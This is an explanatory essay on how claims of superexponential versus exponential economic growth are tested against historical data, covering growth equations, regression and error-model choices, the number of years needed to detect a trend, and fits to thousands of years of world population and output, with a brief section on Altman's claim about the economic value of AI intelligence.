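# Superexponential versus exponential growth in economic value: how the claims are tested against historical data

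## What the competing claims say and what they are measured on

Economic growth is the increase over time in the value of what people produce, which economists usually state as a percentage per year. People have long disagreed about how that percentage changes as an economy gets larger. Growth is exponential if the percentage stays the same, so that every doubling takes equally long, and superexponential if it rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The percentage can also fall, as it does when an economy adds the same amount of output every year.

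The superexponential and exponential views draw on different records. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and found that the growth rate has itself risen. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings perhaps took millennia. The same paper reports that US output per person has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, at an average of 1.7% a year. These findings are compatible because the first concerns total world output over twelve thousand years and the second concerns output per person in one rich country over two hundred. Much of the disagreement about acceleration is about which series to use and over how long a span.

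### Four patterns of growth

Let y be the level of output and t the time in years. The growth rate g is the yearly increase divided by the level, (dy/dt)/y. One equation covers three of the four patterns:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives g = s·y^B. The constant s sets the overall pace. The exponent B is the scale effect, meaning the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to the level: if output rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by about B percent of itself. At B = −1 the equation reduces to dy/dt = s, which is additive growth, and the percentage rate falls as the level rises. At B = 0 the rate is constant and growth is exponential. Any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth. For every B other than 0 the solution is

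y = (y0^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

where y0 is the starting level. When B is positive, the quantity in brackets shrinks to zero at a finite time, and y becomes infinite there. That time is y0^(−B)/(s·B). Since today's growth rate g0 equals s·y0^B, the expression simplifies to

years until infinity = 1/(B·g0)

On the way there the growth rate follows g = g0/(1 − B·g0·t).

If an economy grows at 3% today and B = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for world output, its growth rate rises to about 3.6% after 10 years and 5.9% after 30, and the formula gives infinite output after about 61 years. After 10 years, the economy is still less than 3% larger than one that kept growing at a steady 3%. After 30 years, it is about 40% larger.

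The fourth pattern, double-exponential growth, needs a different equation: dy/dt = k·y·ln y. Its growth rate, k·ln y, increases by a constant percentage each year. The table compares all four patterns starting from the same 3% growth rate. For the double exponential, k is 1.65%, so that its growth rate at first rises as fast as the hyperbolic pattern's.

| Pattern | Equation | Growth rate after 10 years | After 30 years | After 60 years |
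|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | dy/dt = s | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Exponential | dy/dt = s·y | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Double-exponential | dy/dt = k·y·ln y | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Hyperbolic (B = 0.55) | dy/dt = s·y^1.55 | 3.6% | 5.9% | 300% |

On an ordinary graph, a hyperbolic curve looks like a long stagnation followed by an explosion. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) points out that when B = 1, the reciprocal 1/y falls in a straight line, so there is no date at which one gave way to the other. On Nielsen's example curve, a single unchanging equation gives a doubling time of 540 years in the year 1000 and 40 years in the year 2000.

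### Acceleration without a singularity

A singularity, in the mathematical sense, is a finite date at which a formula reaches infinity. Within the family dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), all superexponential growth leads to a singularity, which has encouraged people to treat the two as the same. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this link comes from the choice of equation.

Doubling times show why. In the hyperbolic example, the first doubling takes 19.2 years, the next 13.1, then 9.0, then 6.1. Each takes 68% as long as the last, and because an endless series that shrinks by a fixed proportion has a finite sum, infinitely many doublings fit into 61 years. In the double-exponential example, the doublings take 19.6, 14.8, 11.9 and 9.9 years. These times also keep shrinking, but by a smaller proportion each time. The nth is roughly proportional to 1/n, and a sum of such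 terms grows without limit. Output therefore stays finite at every date, even though it rises faster than any exponential. Ord gives a simpler case, in which output grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on indefinitely, without ever reaching infinity.

Ord adds a physical argument against a singularity. When growth feeds on itself, each improvement has to be made and put to use before it can help produce the next one. If this cycle always takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, so a singularity is impossible however large each improvement is. Ord developed the argument for AI systems that help to build their successors, but it applies to any feedback with a minimum cycle time.

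Historical data can show whether, and by how much, the growth rate has risen with the level of output over the observed range. Whether output is heading for infinity depends on how the equation behaves at levels nobody has seen, so the data cannot show that it is. A forecaster who rejects a predicted date of infinite output as absurd has therefore not given a reason to reject acceleration.

### The series

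Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language companion to the technical paper, puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in purchasing power. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For most dates before 1500, Roodman fills the gaps in income per person by assuming that it rose in step with population, so the early part of the series is close to a population estimate expressed in dollars.

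The inflation adjustment also affects measured growth. The economist Brad De Long, who built an earlier series, added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods. Roodman left this out, reasoning that quality also improved between 800 and 1800 and that he could not quantify the gains. Including the adjustment would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and nothing before, making the series accelerate more.

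Output per person is a country's total output, or gross domestic product (GDP), divided by its population. This measure excludes growth that comes only from having more people. Most tests that use it look at a frontier economy, a country at or near the highest productivity of its time, because poorer countries can grow quickly for a while by copying what richer ones already do. Roodman uses France to represent the frontier because its records go back unusually far and it was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times.

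Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can diverge from output per person. For example, if more adults take jobs, output per person rises even if output per hour does not.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. It is commonly defined as A in the equation Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), where Y is output, K capital, L labour, and a the weight on capital. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* uses a = 0.4 in its rough calculations. With that weight, if output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, TFP grows by 3 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.2%. Because TFP is calculated as a remainder and not observed directly, any error in the figures for output, capital or hours ends up in it.

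A firm's size is usually measured by its revenue or its market value. Revenue is what the firm takes in from sales during a year. It overstates the firm's own contribution to GDP because it includes money passed on to suppliers. Market value is the total price of the firm's shares, and it depends on expectations. Asymco's *Apple's growth vs. top 10 largest market caps* (2010) describes valuation as the present value of future cash flows. Market value can therefore double or halve in a year when production has barely changed. In September 2010, the most valuable company was worth $314 billion, although large companies had briefly reached a trillion dollars in earlier booms.

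A peak outcome is the highest value that any member of a group reaches in a given period. For countries it is typically the output per person of the leading economy, and for firms the revenue or market value of the largest one. Because the leader changes, a peak series combines data from different countries or firms, each chosen because it had the highest value at the time.

Whether growth is exponential or superexponential affects whether a leading economy can increase its relative lead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* notes that under exponential growth at equal rates, relative sizes never change. If the US economy is eight times the size of the British one, it remains eight times the size. If each country's growth rate instead rose with its own output, with B = 0.55, an economy eight times larger would grow about three times as fast, and the ratio between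 the two would keep rising.

### Value measured against intelligence

AI forecasters care about these patterns because AI may be able to do the research that raises productivity, including research on AI itself, and this feedback could raise the growth rate. Some also make a claim about the value of intelligence. Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, does so in "Three Observations", a February 2025 post on his site. The first observation is that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. The third reads: "The socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature." Altman concludes that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

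That conclusion depends heavily on the third observation. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, each further unit of intelligence costs a constant multiple of the last, say ten times as much. Value that grew linearly with intelligence would soon fall far behind this rising cost, but superexponential growth must eventually overtake it.

But the claim relates value to intelligence, so a forecast of economic growth also needs a path for intelligence over time. If resources grow exponentially, the first observation implies that intelligence rises linearly with time, and value would then be superexponential in time too. If resources grow only by a constant amount each year, economic growth can slow down even if Altman's claim is entirely right. For example, let value be e^(I²), where I is intelligence; this is superexponential in I. With resources proportional to t, I becomes ln t, and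 the growth rate of value is 2·ln t/t, which soon starts to fall and keeps falling.

A more basic difficulty is that intelligence has no agreed unit. Claims about output over time use years and dollars of a stated year, which are agreed units even though people dispute the price indexes. If value follows the same curve, e^(I²), it is super-exponential in the score I, but only exponential in a new score J = I², and linear in a score defined as e^(I²). All three scores rank every AI system in the same order, and switching between them changes nothing about the systems or their worth. The word "super-exponential" in Altman's sentence therefore can't be tested until someone fixes the scale.

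*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that claims about the shape of AI progress need an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Chess comes closest to having such a scale, but even there the choice of scale is open. Ord explains that players' Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more fundamental measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points every year is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in odds, by about 78% a year.

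One widely used measure for general AI systems is the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The essay gives 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one version update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. Taking the logarithm of the horizon avoids that result but changes what Altman's claim means. If value grew as e^((ln h)²), with h the horizon in hours, the claim would be true if intelligence were defined as ln h but false if it were defined as h.

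Ord finds that a quantity that reaches infinity at a finite date also does so on a logarithmic scale, whereas a superexponential curve may stop being superexponential. The singularity question therefore depends less on the choice of scale than the question Altman raises does, though some scales, such as a percentage of correct answers, have a ceiling and remove the infinity too.

One way around this problem is to treat Altman's first observation as a definition. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, an essay on LessWrong, defends a scale of this type. It grants that any order-preserving scale is formally valid, but argues that the logarithm of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) is the most natural, because success rates on individual tests then follow symmetrical S-curves of fairly similar width. On such a scale, Altman's third observation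 becomes a definite prediction that each tenfold increase in effective compute should multiply economic value by a larger factor than the previous one did. No one appears to have tested this, and the essay's author concedes in the comments that the economic returns to intelligence are hard to estimate.

Fixing a scale makes measurement possible. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) places models on one capability scale based on their answers to test items, and estimates that an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model version's market share by about fifteen. The estimate applies the same factor to every standard deviation, so it assumes an exponential relation and cannot show whether the relation is superexponential. Market share is also relative. One version's gain is partly another's loss, so the total value of AI to the economy could grow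 much more slowly.

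## How a test separates the two patterns and how many years it needs

Economic output has an agreed unit, unlike intelligence, so analysts can examine the shape of its growth directly. An analyst usually plots the series first, so that one of the patterns becomes a straight line, and then estimates how fast the growth rate has changed. The analyst also has to work out whether chance could have produced a change that large. Most of the disagreement comes from this step, because the answer depends on how one assumes chance enters the series.

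### Plots that straighten the curve

On a graph of the logarithm of output against time, exponential growth is a straight line and superexponential growth bends upward. Johansen and Sornette (2001) used this plot as a test in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They saw upward curvature in world population from the year 0 to 1970, in world GDP from the year 0 to 2000 and in several stock market indices, and concluded that all of them had grown faster than exponentially.

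On a graph of 1/y, a falling straight line means hyperbolic growth with B = 1. Nielsen (2016), in *The Postulate of the Three Regimes of Economic Growth Contradicted by Data*, uses this graph to look for changes of pace in regional output. An upward bend from the line means growth has become slower than the hyperbola, and a downward bend means it has become faster. But the graph magnifies small fluctuations where output is low and compresses recent high values near zero. A doubling from 1 to 2 lowers 1/y by 0.5, while a doubling from 50 to 100 lowers it by only 0.01, so a large recent slowdown can look like a slight bend.

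Neither plot is much use unless the data cover a wide range of output. Suppose output grows exponentially, and someone draws a straight line through the first and last points of the reciprocal plot. If output has only doubled, its true level halfway through the period is 6% above the level the line implies, a gap that ordinary errors in the data could hide. If output has grown tenfold, the gap is 74%. If it has grown a hundredfold, the true level is five times the implied one.

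In general, when growth is hyperbolic with scale effect B, y^(−B) falls in a straight line, so an analyst can estimate the exponent that gives the straightest line instead of trying one plot after another. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) did this in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* for six measures of how well machines store, transmit and process information. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. Their shape parameter λ equals −B, so λ = 0 corresponds to the log plot and λ = −1 to the reciprocal plot. They found λ significantly below zero in all six series and rejected exponential growth. These series measure technical performance, not economic value, but they resemble peak outcomes in that every point is the best performance anyone had achieved by that date.

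### Regressing the growth rate

A regression puts a number on the bend. The simplest version relates each year's growth rate to the date:

g_t = a + b·t + e_t

Here b is the yearly change in the growth rate, which this section calls the drift, and e_t is the shock in year t. Exponential growth means b = 0. The analyst divides the estimate of b by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically differ from the true value by chance. By convention, the analyst rejects b = 0 if the result is above 2 or below −2.

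Another version relates growth to the level of output:

g_t = s·y_(t−1)^B + e_t

Exponential growth now means B = 0. Roodman reports that the economist Michael Kremer ran this kind of regression in 1993 on estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1960. Kremer estimated B at 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112, which is about 11 standard errors above 0 and 2 above 1. Financial economists run a related regression on share prices to test for an explosive root.

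The drift and the scale effect are closely linked. If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate rises by B·g² a year, so an economy growing at 3% with B = 0.55 gains about 0.05 percentage points of growth each year. A positive b means only that growth was faster later on, but a positive B suggests that size itself speeds up growth. A single series can't establish this, because the level and the date rise together in a growing economy. Anything else that raised growth over the same centuries would also raise the estimate of B.

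### Shocks that last and errors that don't

People seldom argue about the size of a trend, as Cohn and Lins (2005) observe about river flow and temperature records. A trend's statistical significance is harder to settle because it depends on assumptions about the random process behind the data. In growth tests, the most important assumption is whether shocks persist.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set out two common error models for series that grow or shrink exponentially. One is a fixed trend with passing noise:

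ln y_t = a + μ·t + e_t

The other is a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

ln y_t = ln y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

In both models, μ is the average growth rate. Suppose a recession cuts output by 5%. With passing noise, output returns to its old path the next year. In a random walk, output stays 5% below that path until another shock moves it. The shocks add up, so the typical distance from the starting trend grows with the square root of time. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 2%, output will typically be about 20% above or below its original trend line after a century. These accumulated shocks can make output look curved on a log plot even when the underlying growth rate is constant.

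Humbert, Mills and colleagues (2009), in *A better way to estimate population trends*, measured what happens when an analyst picks the wrong error model. They studied animal populations, but the equations are the same for economic growth. For each setting, they simulated 5,000 exponentially growing or shrinking populations over 5 to 50 time steps, with both lasting shocks and counting errors. They then fitted several models and checked each one's coverage, meaning how often its 50% confidence interval contained the true growth rate. Ordinary regression of log numbers on time treats every deviation as a counting error. Its intervals became far too narrow once the lasting shocks were a tenth as large as the counting errors, and longer series made this worse. A model with only lasting shocks gave intervals that were too wide when counting errors dominated. A model that estimated the size of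 both usually had coverage within 10 percentage points of the correct 50%, and it improved with more data.

Economic history has both problems. Recessions and wars can lower modern output for a long time, while the figures for antiquity contain large estimation errors. If a historian's figure for 1600 is 10% too high, growth over the previous century comes out about 0.1 percentage points a year too high, and growth over the following century too low by the same amount. That is a large error when true growth is only a few tenths of a percent a year. Such an error also tends to lower the estimate of B, because an overestimated level comes just before an underestimated growth rate.

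The residuals, or gaps between the data and the fitted curve, can reveal a wrong model. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of an accelerating series lies below the data at both ends and above them in the middle. Neighbouring residuals then have the same sign much more often than independent errors would, a pattern called serial correlation. Lasting shocks around a correct straight line also produce serial correlation, so it does not show on its own whether the curve or the error model is wrong. Examining growth rates instead of levels helps to distinguish the two cases. The shocks of a random walk are independent from year to year in growth rates, whereas if an exponential curve is wrong because growth is accelerating, the growth rates drift upward.

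Ignoring serial correlation makes a trend look much more certain than it is. Kirchner (1996), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, warns that serial correlation can produce visually convincing but spurious trends. Once the correlation between neighbouring residuals reaches about 0.6, the true standard error of a slope is more than twice the one that ordinary regression gives.

Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, try to deal with this in comparing additive and exponential growth. They use GDP per person in 18 rich countries between 1960 and 2013. They first compare R², the share of the variation in the data that each curve accounts for, but they regard this as merely descriptive because it takes no account of lasting shocks. Their tests gave no strong evidence against lasting shocks in any country except Switzerland. They therefore modelled the yearly increase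 in GDP per person instead of its level:

increase in year t = b0·(1 + r)^(t−1) + error

The increase is constant when r = 0, which is additive growth, and grows exponentially when r is above 0. The test covered 50 values of r from 0 to 6%, allowed each year's error to depend on earlier errors, and kept the value with the best score after a penalty for complexity.

Superexponential growth makes the errors even harder to model. When the growth rate depends on the level of output, a lucky shock raises output, which raises the growth rate, which raises output further. Roodman points out that Kremer's regression leaves this feedback out of the errors. The regression uses the same form of equation, with simple independent shocks, for intervals of every length, but if that form holds for five-year intervals, it can't hold for ten-year intervals. The regression therefore probably understates the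 chance of extreme outcomes. Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 for GWP comes from a model that adds a shock at every instant. Some of the difference from Kremer's 1.22 may come from the data, since Kremer used population.

### Likelihood ratios and the price of a parameter

Once each growth model specifies how its errors are distributed, one can calculate how probable the observed data are under it. Suppose one model predicts growth of 3% a year and another predicts 4%, both with normally distributed shocks that have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If growth turns out to be 5%, the likelihood ratio is 1.45 in favour of the 4% model. Ten independent years at 5% raise it to about 42, because the ratios multiply. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the same ten years give a ratio of only 2.6, so a wrong estimate of volatility can greatly misstate the strength of the evidence.

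The LessWrong essay *Report likelihood ratios* tests the economist Thomas Philippon's claim that TFP grows by constant amounts. On US data since 1954, it finds a likelihood ratio of about 50 in favour of additive over exponential growth. But the yearly swings in TFP growth have become smaller over that period. The additive model implies this decline because its shocks have a constant absolute size, which is a smaller percentage of a higher level of TFP. The exponential model does not, because its shocks are a constant percentage. When both models allow volatility to decline, the ratio falls to 1.56, so almost all of the apparent evidence about the trend came from the change in volatility. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 1.56 gives additive growth a probability of 61%.

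A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if growth is exponential. It can't replace this comparison because it doesn't measure how probable that result would be if growth were superexponential, and both patterns may fit the data badly.

A model with more parameters has more freedom to fit noise, so its likelihood needs a discount. Two standard scores do this, and in both a lower score is better:

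AIC = 2k − 2·ln L

BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L

L is the likelihood, k the number of parameters and n the number of observations. Suppose that letting B differ from zero makes 100 years of data 20 times as probable. The term −2·ln L then falls by 6.0, while the extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC and 4.6 to the BIC. Both scores fall, which supports keeping B. If the data were only five times as probable, the term would fall by 3.2, enough to lower the AIC but not the BIC. With 100 observations, each new parameter must make the data more than ten times as probable to lower the BIC.

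### Why breaks can imitate any curve

A structural break lets a model change its growth rate at some date and keep the new rate. A model with enough breaks can follow any smooth curve. For example, three ten-year segments of steady growth, at 3.3%, 4.0% and 5.1%, stay within 2% of the path of the hyperbolic economy that starts at 3% growth with B = 0.55 over its first 30 years. If yearly shocks are also about 2%, it is hard to tell from the data whether growth accelerated continuously or jumped twice. Halving the length of the segments cuts the remaining gap to roughly a quarter.

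Nagy and colleagues compared their hyperbolic curves with a model of two exponential pieces joined at a date estimated from the data. The two-piece model had a better BIC in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to decide between the models. Their curves were close together over the period with data and diverged widely afterwards. A simple exponential did clearly worse than either. However, the usual significance test is too lenient when comparing it with the two-piece model, because a search over every possible break date will find the one where random variation looks most like a break.

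Hand-picking the dates where growth changes makes the test less reliable, because "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments", as the investor Steve Jurvetson warned in a remark quoted by Nagy and colleagues. Each break also adds at least two parameters, its date and the new growth rate. Philippon described British productivity since the Middle Ages as four straight segments. *Report likelihood ratios* counts 11 parameters in this description: three dates, four growth rates and four levels of volatility. A plain exponential has two, so it is no surprise that the segments fit better. When the essay gave an exponential model the same number of breaks, starting the search from Philippon's dates, the exponential version fit better by a factor of 3,742. The essay warns that the size of this factor is unreliable, since the software may have missed the best fit, but the result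 shows how much the first comparison depended on the unequal number of parameters.

### Forecasting data the model has not seen

Another safeguard is to fit each model to the early part of a series and test its forecasts against the rest. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies. They prefer it to measuring fit on the same data because real forecasters also have to predict data they haven't seen, and this matters most when every available model is partly wrong. On average, the random walk model made better forecasts than a fixed trend, especially over short horizons.

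The held-out period has to be long enough for the gap between the forecasts to exceed the typical error. Over ten years, lasting shocks of 2% a year add up to a typical error of 6.3%. That is more than twice the gap between an economy growing at a steady 3% a year and the hyperbolic one with B = 0.55, so the outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was right. After 30 years the gap is about 40%, while the typical error is 11%, or 12.5% if the forecaster had to estimate the average growth rate from the previous century.

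Even a long comparison can't separate two models that make the same predictions. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested whether costs fall exponentially with time or as a function of total production to date. The two models forecast costs almost equally well because production had also grown exponentially. The end date can matter too. Lange and colleagues chose not to judge their models on the last few years of data because those years included the financial crisis.

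### How many years it takes

With independent yearly shocks of standard deviation σ, one can calculate in advance how large a drift a test could find. The variance of a regression slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the years from their midpoint. For T consecutive years that sum is almost exactly T³/12, so

standard error of the drift = σ·√(12/T³)

For a national economy with σ = 2%, a century of data gives a standard error of 0.0069 percentage points a year for the trend in the growth rate. To reach two standard errors, the growth rate has to rise by about 1.4 points over the century, for instance from 2% to 3.4%. With 30 years of data, it has to rise by about 2.5 points. For a single firm, whose growth typically varies by 30% from year to year, it has to rise by 29 points even with 50 years of data.

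These figures are optimistic because, if the true rise is exactly two standard errors, the estimate will fall short of the threshold half the time. In *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) used 3.3 standard errors for environmental records, which gives a 90% chance of detection. The table applies both standards to growth rates. Each entry is the rise over the whole period, in percentage points.

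| Years of data | Economy (σ = 2%), two standard errors | Economy, 90% chance of detection | Firm (σ = 30%), two standard errors | Firm, 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 66 | 108 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 38 | 63 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 29 | 48 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 21 | 34 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 15 | 24 |

The same formula gives the number of years needed to detect a drift of known size. If growth rises by 0.05 percentage points a year and σ is 2%, a 90% chance of detection takes about 59 years. Serial correlation increases the time needed. Weatherhead and colleagues show that a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring observations multiplies the standard error by 1.73, which here would raise 59 years to about 86. They also found that a sudden shift in a record, which a new instrument can cause, may add 50% or more to the time required. A new statistical method could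 cause a similar shift in growth rates if it raised measured growth from some date onward, for example by counting more improvements in quality.

Switching from annual to quarterly data doesn't make the two patterns easier to separate. There are four times as many quarterly figures, but each one, expressed as an annual rate, is twice as noisy, and the two effects cancel exactly if the shocks are independent. Only a longer span, smaller shocks or more independent series will help.

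Even if 30 years of data show no significant drift in a country's growth rate, the rate could still have risen or fallen by 2 percentage points. An economy that starts at 2% growth with B = 0.55 would need about 50 years for its acceleration to reach two standard errors. Farmer and Lafond make a similar point about Moore's law, the roughly exponential improvement of computer chips. They suggest that a steady exponential may be a good approximation only over 50 years or less, because studies of computing over longer periods find superexponential improvement.

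The formula rules out most claims about single firms. A firm whose growth rate doubled from 10% to 20% would need 432 years of data for the change to reach two standard errors. *Bubble, Critical Zone and the Crash of Royal Ahold* reports clear superexponential growth in a Dutch supermarket group's sales and earnings over only ten years, from 1991 to 2001. Even if the group's yearly shocks were only 5%, its growth rate would have had to rise by 11 percentage points over the decade to reach two standard errors. The paper's likelihood ratio test compares one superexponential curve with another that adds a cyclical term, so it doesn't test whether growth accelerated.

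Series on AI capabilities are shorter still. In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes to detect superexponential progress in AI by looking for a positive third derivative, meaning that the acceleration is increasing. Orban tested the method only on simulated data, where it found 85% to 95% of the true cases and raised false alarms in 5% to 15% of the others, depending on the noise. The criterion is also too weak, because ordinary exponential growth has a positive third derivative, and so does t³, whose percentage growth rate falls. Orban acknowledges that the condition does not guarantee shrinking doubling times.

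A long record helps because it contains more years and because output changes much more over it. With B = 0.55, one doubling of output raises a growth rate of 2% to 2.9%, a change that a few decades of ordinary fluctuations can hide. A hundredfold increase in output would multiply the growth rate by more than twelve, which can show up even in poor data. The strongest statistical case for acceleration therefore comes from estimates of world output that go back thousands of years.

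## Fitting accelerating curves to thousands of years of world output

Analysts began fitting accelerating curves to such long records in 1960. They first used population because estimates of ancient output came only decades later. Population is a fair substitute for output over most of history, since until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence and total output grew mainly because the population grew.

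### A date for infinite population

In *Doomsday*, a 1960 article in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot predicted that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they chose a Friday the 13th as a joke, but the equation behind the date was serious.

Exponential growth requires no contact between people. If two separate populations each grow at 2% a year, their total does too. In reality people compete for land and food, and they copy each other's inventions, so the growth rate should depend on how many people there are. The three authors therefore let it vary with a power of the population, which gives the hyperbolic equation already introduced, dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Written with T, the date at which y becomes infinite, its solution is

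y = (s·B·(T − t))^(−1/B)

Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line:

ln y = constant − (1/B)·ln(T − t)

Someone who has already chosen T can therefore estimate B with ordinary least squares. Roodman thinks the three probably did this, after choosing T somewhat informally. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they used 24 estimates of world population from AD 0 to 1958 and found a B of about 1.

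With B = 1, population doubles whenever the remaining time halves, and the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left. The table compares these predictions with the population figures in Roodman's data.

| Date | Years left | Predicted population (billions) | Actual population | Predicted growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
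| 1993 | 33.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 16.7 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| 2018 | 8.4 | 21.6 | 7.5 | 12% | 1.1% |

In 1993, halfway from 1960 to the predicted date, the world still had slightly more people than the formula predicted, but population was growing only half as fast as predicted. The growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, and by 2020 it had fallen by half. When the predicted day came, the world had a little over 8 billion people. A forecast of levels can look right for decades after the growth rate has diverged from the prediction, so it makes sense to test growth rates directly.

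Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, plotted the reciprocal of world output and drew a straight line through the points from AD 1000 to 1955. The line reaches zero, meaning infinite output, in 1972. It implies output of about $16 trillion in 1965, in 1990 dollars, but actual output was $10.7 trillion. Growth also slowed in every region except Asia, 22 to 40 years before the region's own line reaches zero. Nielsen ended each fitted period where the data left the line, so the close fit within each period partly reflects that choice.

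### Kremer's regression

Kremer's 1993 regression of growth rates on population improved on this because each prediction starts from the latest observed population. A lasting shock such as a plague therefore makes only one prediction inaccurate, not all the later ones too.

Kremer also had a theory that predicts B. Let output be (A·L)^(1−α), where A is technology, L is population, and α reflects the limited supply of land. People multiply until income per person falls to subsistence, so output per person stays constant. Better technology then produces more people and not richer ones:

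α × (growth rate of L) = (1 − α) × (growth rate of A)

Kremer assumed that a larger population has proportionally more inventors, whose ideas everyone can use, so that the growth rate of A is proportional to L. The growth rate of population must then also be proportional to L, which means B = 1.

The earliest figures in Kremer's population series, from the ecologist Edward Deevey, are 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. For 10,000 BCE to 1900, Kremer used an atlas of population history by McEvedy and Jones. The estimate of 1.22 from data up to 1960 is somewhat above the predicted value of 1, and another of Kremer's regressions gives 1.03. Stopping in 1960 helps the theory, because birth rates began to fall around the world soon afterwards. The theory does not account for this decline, since it assumes that people use extra output to have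 more children.

Kremer's other check compares regions that rising seas and oceans kept apart. Those with more people should have advanced faster, and *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports that they did, with Eurasia and Africa ahead of the Americas, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. Because the comparison is made at a single date, it separates the effect of population size from the effect of time, which a single world series can't do. But with only four regions, differences in climate, crops or animals could produce the same ranking.

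### Many curves that fit almost equally well

Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* returned to fitting levels, this time for output and share prices as well as population. The share indices were the Dow Jones since 1790, the S&P since 1871, and four regional and global indices from the twentieth century. The paper concluded that population and the economy were heading for a singularity at about the same time, 2052 ± 10.

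They also acknowledged that the exponent and the date of infinity are hard to determine together in any such fit. An earlier date with a flatter curve can pass almost as close to the data as a later date with a steeper one, so when they fitted the exponent and date together by computer, they found many solutions whose typical errors differed by a few percent at most. They first dealt with this by setting the date by hand, to 2030, 2040 or 2050 for population, and checking how straight the resulting plot was. Later dates fitted the recent data better and the early data somewhat worse.

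When they fitted a smooth curve to population and let the date of the singularity vary, the fit gave 2078. The curve's exponent of −1.9 corresponds to B = 0.53, about half of Kremer's estimate. They then added ripples around the curve that become more frequent as the singularity approaches. The typical error fell from about 111 million people to 30 million, and the date moved to 2056. But this equation has seven adjustable numbers and they had only 19 observations, so we should expect a much closer fit. A second solution for the population data put the date at 2079.

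The range of ±10 years is not a standard error. To obtain it, they refitted the rippled curve after removing a few observations from the beginning or end of the series. Seven of the eight versions gave dates between 2043 and 2062. They left out the eighth, which used data up to 1970 and gave 2034. The versions that differ only in where the data stop are the most informative:

| Last year of data | Estimated date of infinity | Years still to go |
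|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

If population were following a hyperbola, the estimated date at which it becomes infinite would stay roughly fixed, and the time remaining would shrink by one year every year. With three more decades of data, the estimated time remaining was still about 60 years. Under hyperbolic growth the time remaining is 1/(B·g), so it can stay constant only if the growth rate g stops rising or the estimate of B falls.

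Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They argued that real singularities are always rounded off, as friction keeps a spinning coin from reaching infinite speed, and that the slowdown was a sign that humanity was entering the transition. This makes the theory very hard to test, because almost any record would fit if accelerating growth counts as evidence of a coming singularity and slowing growth counts as evidence that the transition has begun.

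### The logarithm of output

For output and share prices, they fitted the power law to the logarithm of the series instead of to the series itself:

ln y = a·(T − t)^z

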